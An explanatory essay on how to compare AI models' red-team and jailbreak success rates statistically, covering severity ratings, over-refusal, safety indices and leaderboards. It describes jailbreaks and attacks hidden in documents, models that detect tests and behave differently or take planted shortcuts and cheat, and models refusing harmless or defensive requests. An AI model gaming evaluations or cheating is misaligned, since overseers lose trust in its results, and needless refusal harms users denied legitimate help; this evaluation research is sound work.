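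The standard method for an indirect comparison uses only the comparisons within each study. *Assessing the comparative effects of interventions in COPD* credits it to Bucher and colleagues in 1997. A's rate is half of C's in one study, and B's rate is half of C's in the other, so the estimated ratio of A's rate to B's is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.6, because the estimate contains the chance errors of both studies.

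*Estimating the Power of Indirect Comparisons* reports that, when all the trials are similar, an indirect comparison needs four times as many trials as a direct one to be equally precise. The number doubles because the errors of two comparisons add together, and doubles again because the trials must be divided between those comparisons.

*The hazards of using hazard ratios from proportional hazard models* gives three conditions for a valid indirect comparison. One is that the common comparator must be the same in both studies, so C can't have been updated in between. Another is that the measure of effect must carry over from one study to the other. The choice of measure matters here, as it does when correcting for drift. In percentage points, A beats C by 4 and B beats C by 6, so A would look 2 points weaker than B instead of equal to it.

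The remaining condition is that the studies must be balanced on anything that changes the size of the effect. Red-team comparisons are most likely to fail on this condition. Suppose the first team typed its attacks into the chat and the second hid them in documents. A breaks on 4% of both kinds and B on 6% of both, but C breaks on 8% of typed attacks and 12% of hidden ones. Both teams would get the results above, and the indirect comparison would make A and B look equal, even though A breaks a third less often. The direct comparison of 4% with 6% would have been right.

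Distinguishing between the two explanations requires information beyond the four rates. An indirect comparison therefore makes sense if both teams used the same goals, kinds of attack, budget and judge, and differed mainly in skill. Even then, greater skill may affect C differently from A and B.

### Where the analogy with medicine breaks down

A developer who reads a red-team protocol can train its model on the listed goals, whereas publishing a drug trial's protocol doesn't change the disease. Kaur also warns that a model may behave differently if it infers that someone is testing it. Random assignment still gives a fair comparison of the systems as they behaved during the test, but it can't show that they behave the same way with real customers. The shop's team can reduce the problem by keeping the goals secret until testing ends and by using ordinary accounts, so that providers can't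 easily identify the testers' traffic.

Attackers also look for the weakest point, whereas a drug trial usually reports its patients' average result. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) scored 18 models on 1,188 safety test items, presenting each item in four altered versions and one simulated deployment. Using each item's lowest score instead of its average lowered the models' overall scores by 14 to 37 points and could change their order.

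Part of any such fall is arithmetic. If a model has an independent 90% chance of passing each of an item's five versions, its average score is 90%, but its chance of passing all five is only 0.9⁵, or 59%. The score can therefore fall 31 points even if the model has no particular weak spot.

In the shop's trial, the worst case could reverse the main result. Eight testers pursued each goal on each model. If the 77 successes on A covered 22 goals and the 42 on B covered 29, then 46% of the goals would have been reached by at least one tester on A, and 60% on B. A shop with thousands of customers, a few of whom share tricks online, might then reasonably prefer A.

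Random assignment, concealment, equal budgets and registration still matter just as much when the trial measures the best attack instead of the average one. But the quantity being estimated and the statistics have to change. The best of eight testers will usually beat the best of four, so every model needs the same number of testers. The ordinary formula for a confidence interval around an average also no longer applies.

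Finally, a provider may add new filters to a model a week after its trial, whereas a drug stays the same. The trial remains a sound comparison of the versions it tested, but a long follow-up, common in medicine, would study a series of different products. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state the conditions under which they are valid and expire automatically when those conditions are no longer met. They also want new releases and serious incidents to trigger new reviews. The shop could prepare by registering a shorter version of its trial in advance, setting aside new goals for it, and running it whenever a provider announces an update.

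## What a difference in success rates says about safety

Suppose the team in the running example repeats its test with every fault corrected. It makes 1,000 independent attempts on each model, and again 4% succeed against A and 9% against B. A does break less often than B under these conditions. Whether A is safer depends on things the two percentages don't measure, starting with what an attacker gains from each success.

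The size of one model's lead over another depends on the kind of harm. In November 2026 Gray Swan, which sells security testing, published results for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Single attempts at chemical misuse succeeded 5.7% of the time against Gemini and 1.4% against Astra, a ratio of about four. For biological misuse the rates were 6.2% and 2.9%, a ratio of about two. On ordinary tasks, Gemini's agents cheated in 8.0% of runs and Astra's in 0.8%, a ratio of ten. Astra did better each time, but calculating how many times safer it is overall requires deciding how much each harm counts.

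### Successes that yield little

Jailbreaking can make a model worse at the task the attacker wants done, which researchers call the jailbreak tax. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* (2026), a podcast interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, covers conflicting evidence on its size. Researchers at ETH Zurich jailbroke a model trained to refuse mathematics questions, and its accuracy fell by up to 92%. Later work at Anthropic found almost no loss in newer frontier models. Gleave concludes that nobody should rely on the jailbreak tax for safety.

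Jailbreaking can make a model's answers less accurate, which can distort a comparison if it happens to one model and not the other. If attacks succeed 4% of the time against A and 9% against B, A looks safer. But if A's jailbroken answers are correct 90% of the time and B's only 30%, attackers get a correct harmful answer on 3.6% of attempts against A and 2.7% against B. Success rates can also mislead when a model was never capable of the task, since breaking its safeguards gives the attacker nothing useful.

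Testers can partly measure how much a harmful answer gives away by grading answers instead of only counting them. In *FORTRESS*, Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 adversarial prompts on threats to national security and public safety, each with its own four to seven yes-or-no questions about the answer. They work at Scale AI, which sells evaluation services. With this grading, a model that gives away one point out of seven scores differently from one that gives away all seven.

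### Rating jailbreaks by severity

Developers disagree about which jailbreaks are serious. According to The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI has reported universal jailbreaks that it considered highly severe, and one developer replied that the problem was not on its roadmap. Another developer gave the same kind of output its top priority.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, proposed a common rating for jailbreaks, based on how much capability a jailbreak gives the attacker, how broad its scope is and how easy it is to deploy. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares it to CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10 and decide which to fix first. Developers would have an interest in low ratings for their own products, so it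 matters who assigns them.

An invented scale shows how such a rating could change a ranking. Each jailbreak gets 1 to 3 points on each of the three factors, and its severity is the product of the three. Every success against A or B then counts for the severity of the jailbreak behind it:

| Successes in 1,000 attempts | Capability gain | Scope | Ease | Severity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
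| A: 30 serious | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 | 540 |
| A: 10 minor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| B: 80 minor | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 240 |
| B: 10 moderate | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 80 |

Fewer than half as many attacks succeed against model A as against model B, but A scores 550 points to B's 320, so A now looks less safe.

That result depends on multiplying the factors. Adding them would give each serious success 8 points and each of B's minor ones 5, for totals of 270 for A and 460 for B, so A would look safer again. Multiplying seems more sensible, because with adding, a jailbreak that provides hardly any useful help can still get more than half the maximum score for being easy to use. But no formula can determine how many minor failures are as bad as one serious failure. A team should choose its formula before testing and publish the number of successes at each level, so that readers who disagree can apply their own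 weights.

Weighting also makes the comparison less precise. A's score comes almost entirely from 30 successes, and if one jailbreak produced all of them, they show only one serious weakness.

### One reusable attack or many isolated ones

If a single jailbreak did produce A's 30 serious successes, anyone who learns it can use it, including people who could never have found it themselves. But the developer may be able to block it after learning of it, which would leave A with 10 successes, or 1%. B's 90 successes might come from 90 unrelated prompts that no single patch would fix. In that case, A would be more dangerous than B until the jailbreak was blocked, and perhaps safer afterward.

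This is why FAR.AI counts universal jailbreaks instead of individual harmful answers. The Cognitive Revolution reports that a few of FAR.AI's attacks worked in up to four domains of harm. But the interview also raises the possibility that testers underrate targeted jailbreaks. Someone who wants one particular answer doesn't need an attack that also works on dozens of other requests, so a model with no universal jailbreak may still give them that answer.

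### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Less extreme caution can also improve a model's score while making it less useful. Gleave reports that a question to Claude Fable 5 about how sake is fermented was passed to a less capable model because the system misclassified it as a risky biology question. FAR.AI's leaderboard used only harmful requests, so mistakes like this don't lower a model's rank.

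Because most users are harmless, a small rise in wrongful refusals affects many people. Suppose a service gets a million requests, of which 100 are malicious. Replacing B with A would cut the expected number of successful attacks from nine to four. If A also refuses an extra 2% of harmless requests, that adds about 20,000 wrongful refusals. This could be a good trade if the five prevented attacks would have helped someone build a weapon, but not if they would have produced rude jokes.

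Refusals can also make the world less safe. According to Gleave, after one of OpenAI's test agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI had to use an open-weight model to investigate because closed models refused to help with the defensive analysis. Gleave thinks developers can reasonably have their models refuse a wide range of borderline questions in biology but not in cybersecurity, where malicious and ordinary programming are too similar.

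Some tests measure both kinds of error. Stanford AIMS Lab describes *XSTest* as a set of 450 prompts that mixes harmless requests that sound dangerous with similar ones that are dangerous. Kaiyom and colleagues included it in their 2024 leaderboard, but the lab now lists it as saturated, so it does little to distinguish the best models. According to Scale Labs, FORTRESS pairs every adversarial prompt with a harmless one, which makes it harder for a model to score well by refusing a whole subject.

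### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

On 1 December 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched an index that combines both errors in a single score. The firm's *Toward a safer future* (2026) lists five components, four of them from public evaluations: FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench (the "OR" stands for "over-refusal"). The firm built the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to test whether models still refuse under common attack techniques.

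The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and have no legitimate use. It leaves out bias, manipulation and data privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgement or context. This avoids many disputes about whether a prompt is harmful, but a model could rank first and still handle private data badly. Nvidia and Microsoft, which both develop models, helped write the risk taxonomy published with the index, and its supporters include Gray Swan and Scale.

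The score is a mean of two rates, the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on refusals. The choice of weight can decide which model wins. In an invented example, model X refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 95% of harmless ones, while model Y refuses 98% and answers 70%:

| Weight on refusals | Model X | Model Y | A model that refuses everything |
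|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5 | 84.0 | 50 |
| 70% | 91.5 | 89.6 | 70 |
| 80% | 91.0 | 92.4 | 80 |

X leads until the weight reaches about 76%. These are ordinary weighted averages, which give a useless model a respectable score, whereas a harmonic mean would give it zero. A buyer with a strong view on over-refusal should look at the two rates separately.

Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' services and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, reasoning that a motivated attacker would access them that way. Any filters the developers run on those services therefore count in the proprietary models' favor.

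The firm also distinguishes refusals at the API, where the provider's service blocks a request, from refusals by the model itself. Suppose two products each stop 95 of 100 harmful requests. The first provider's filter blocks 5 and its model refuses 90, while the second provider's filter blocks 55 and its model refuses 40. Their scores are identical, but a customer who gets the second model from a host without the filter takes a much bigger risk. The second model refused 40 of the 45 requests that reached it, and the test doesn't show how many of the other 55 it would have refused, so the customer can't assume it would refuse only 40 of the 100.

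### Attackers who can choose another model

A ranking scores each model separately, but someone looking for harmful help can try several. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes this as a race in which the attacker may give up, get caught or find a model whose safeguards fail. FAR.AI concludes that the whole market's security depends heavily on its weakest accessible frontier models.

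For example, suppose a market has four equally capable models, and an attacker makes one attempt on each. Attempts succeed 1% of the time on three of the models and 40% of the time on the fourth. If the attempts are independent, the attacker's chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³ × 0.6, or 41.8%. Cutting the success rate on one of the three stronger models from 1% to 0.1% would lower that chance to 41.3%, while halving the rate on the weakest model would lower it to 22.4%.

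Better safeguards at the leading companies may do less for public safety than the falling success rates of attacks on their models suggest. Gleave argues that if every American developer adopted the best available safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China. FAR.AI tests each leading open-weight model when it comes out and, according to The Cognitive Revolution, has always broken it within a few hours.

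The argument is weaker if the easy model is also much less capable, because an attacker who switches to it gets less help. It hardly applies to hijacking, where the company that runs the agent chooses the model. A thief who wants to rob that company's customers has to attack the agent it uses, even if other agents are easier to hijack, so the full difference between A and B matters to the company.

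### Models that recognise a test

A test result is a good guide to real use only if the model behaves similarly in both. Models increasingly recognise tests, and some change their behaviour more than others when they do.

Anthropic looks for awareness of being tested in automated audits of its models. An investigator examines the model's internal states, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test appears to have shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that level for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The post's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, a reader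 can't tell how far to discount the model's results.

One small experiment did estimate the effect. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting shortcut planted in it. Half the runs began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The models took the shortcut this often:

| | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Gap |
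|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 57% | 34% | 23 points |
| With the line | 53% | 7% | 46 points |

Adding one sentence doubled the gap between the models, though the exact figures may not hold up because the work took a couple of days and the comparison used a single environment. Fable 5.2 also looked far more honest than its rivals on a wider set of planted shortcuts, which it took about 10% of the time on average, compared with roughly 30% for the next best model. But when peralice gave it an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws, it cheated.

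Models don't always behave better when they recognise a test. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations from real use, where agents met warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly had the largest gaps between tests and real use, so a test like this could rank two models by how well they guess its purpose.

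The problem is not confined to American models. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research, a safety lab in Singapore, gave Kimi K2.6 a score of 60% for awareness of tests. Chinese models had been near zero only months earlier, according to Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*. A comparison between an old version of a model and a new one may now partly reflect how well each spots a test. (Neo Research's 60% and Anthropic's 43% come from different measures and say nothing about which model is more aware.)

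Most of this evidence concerns how agents behave on assigned tasks. Recognizing a test may matter less for jailbreaks, since a criminal's prompts look about as strange as a tester's.

Developers can check test results against real use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) proposes taking real conversations, removing identifying details, and seeing how a new model would behave in them. But as OpenAI acknowledges, outside evaluators generally can't get such data because users' conversations are private. They are therefore less able than developers to check whether their comparisons of rival companies' models hold in real use, even though they are best placed to make those comparisons.

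### Which model did better, and why

A comparison of finished products can show which one breaks less often, and a buyer may not need to know more than that. But it can't show a developer who wants to copy the winner why it did better, because the models differ in their training, filters, monitoring and much else, and any of these could explain the result.

Suppose attacks succeed 4% of the time against product X, which has a filter, and 9% of the time against product Y, which has none. X's lower rate may come from its filter rather than from better refusal training. If attacks on X succeed 12% of the time with the filter off, its training is actually weaker than Y's. Only testing X with and without the filter can show this, and outsiders usually need the developer's help to do that. Anthropic has published results of this kind for Opus 4.6, with its additional safeguards on and off.

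Testing one safeguard at a time can still mislead if safeguards overlap. In another invented case, refusal training alone stops 80 of 100 attacks and a filter alone also stops 80, but 75 of those are the same attacks. The success rates are:

| | No filter | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal training | 100% | 20% |
| Refusal training | 20% | 15% |

The filter prevents 80 successes on an untrained model but only 5 on a trained one. A developer who removed the safeguards from the finished product one at a time would find that removing either made little difference, although removing both would let many more attacks succeed. If the two failed independently, only 4% of attacks would get past both. Gleave warns of a similar overlap with probes, detectors that read a model's internal activations. Probes take little compute to run, but several defences that rely on the same activations may fail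 together.

Comparing one product's results across domains can at least narrow the possible explanations. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted FAR.AI's attacks much better in biology than in the other domains, which suggests that their developers know how to build stronger safeguards but haven't applied them everywhere. Gleave suggests several reasons: the industry started with biology, its voluntary commitments focused there, and the line between harmful and harmless questions is clearer in biology than in chemistry. The success rates are consistent with all of these reasons and don't show how much each one matters.

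### The dispute over public rankings

FAR.AI makes a strong case for publishing rankings despite these problems. Developers usually describe their safeguards in their own terms and compare a new model with their previous one, which shows improvement but not whether a competitor does better. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that every weakness FAR.AI found belongs to a known class of attack, and that other companies already use defences against these attacks. A developer can therefore learn from a poor result that it has fallen behind on something it could fix. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard based on those defences, which governments could require when they buy AI systems or use to decide which models need closer testing. A private report evidently wasn't enough to persuade the developer who told FAR.AI that fixing a severe jailbreak was not on its roadmap, which is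 a good argument for publicity.

Much of the case against treating test results as a measure of overall safety comes from organisations that publish such results. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* warns that a good grade means relatively low risk compared with other available models, within the scope of the test, and doesn't mean that a system is free of risk. The benchmark uses artificial single prompts, so it can't show how a model behaves in a long conversation. Few people who see a grade in an advertisement will know about these limits, and a hospital might drop its own checks because its assistant ranked first.

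Rankings also give developers a reason to train for the test. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data, and FAR.AI held back some of its attacks. Neither precaution fully solves the problem, because a developer can learn which kinds of attack a ranking uses and block those without making the model more robust to others. Attackers can also use a published ranking to choose which model to try first, although a persistent attacker would probably find that out anyway.

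The case for publishing a ranking is strongest for the models at the bottom. If hundreds of attacks built largely from public material work on a model, its safeguards have a serious problem, whatever the ranking's other faults. A model that withstood the same attacks may still fall to a better attacker. FAR.AI likewise treats its own standard as a minimum, so passing it doesn't certify a model. Buyers can reasonably use the ranking to rule a model out, but they need further evidence before trusting the top model.
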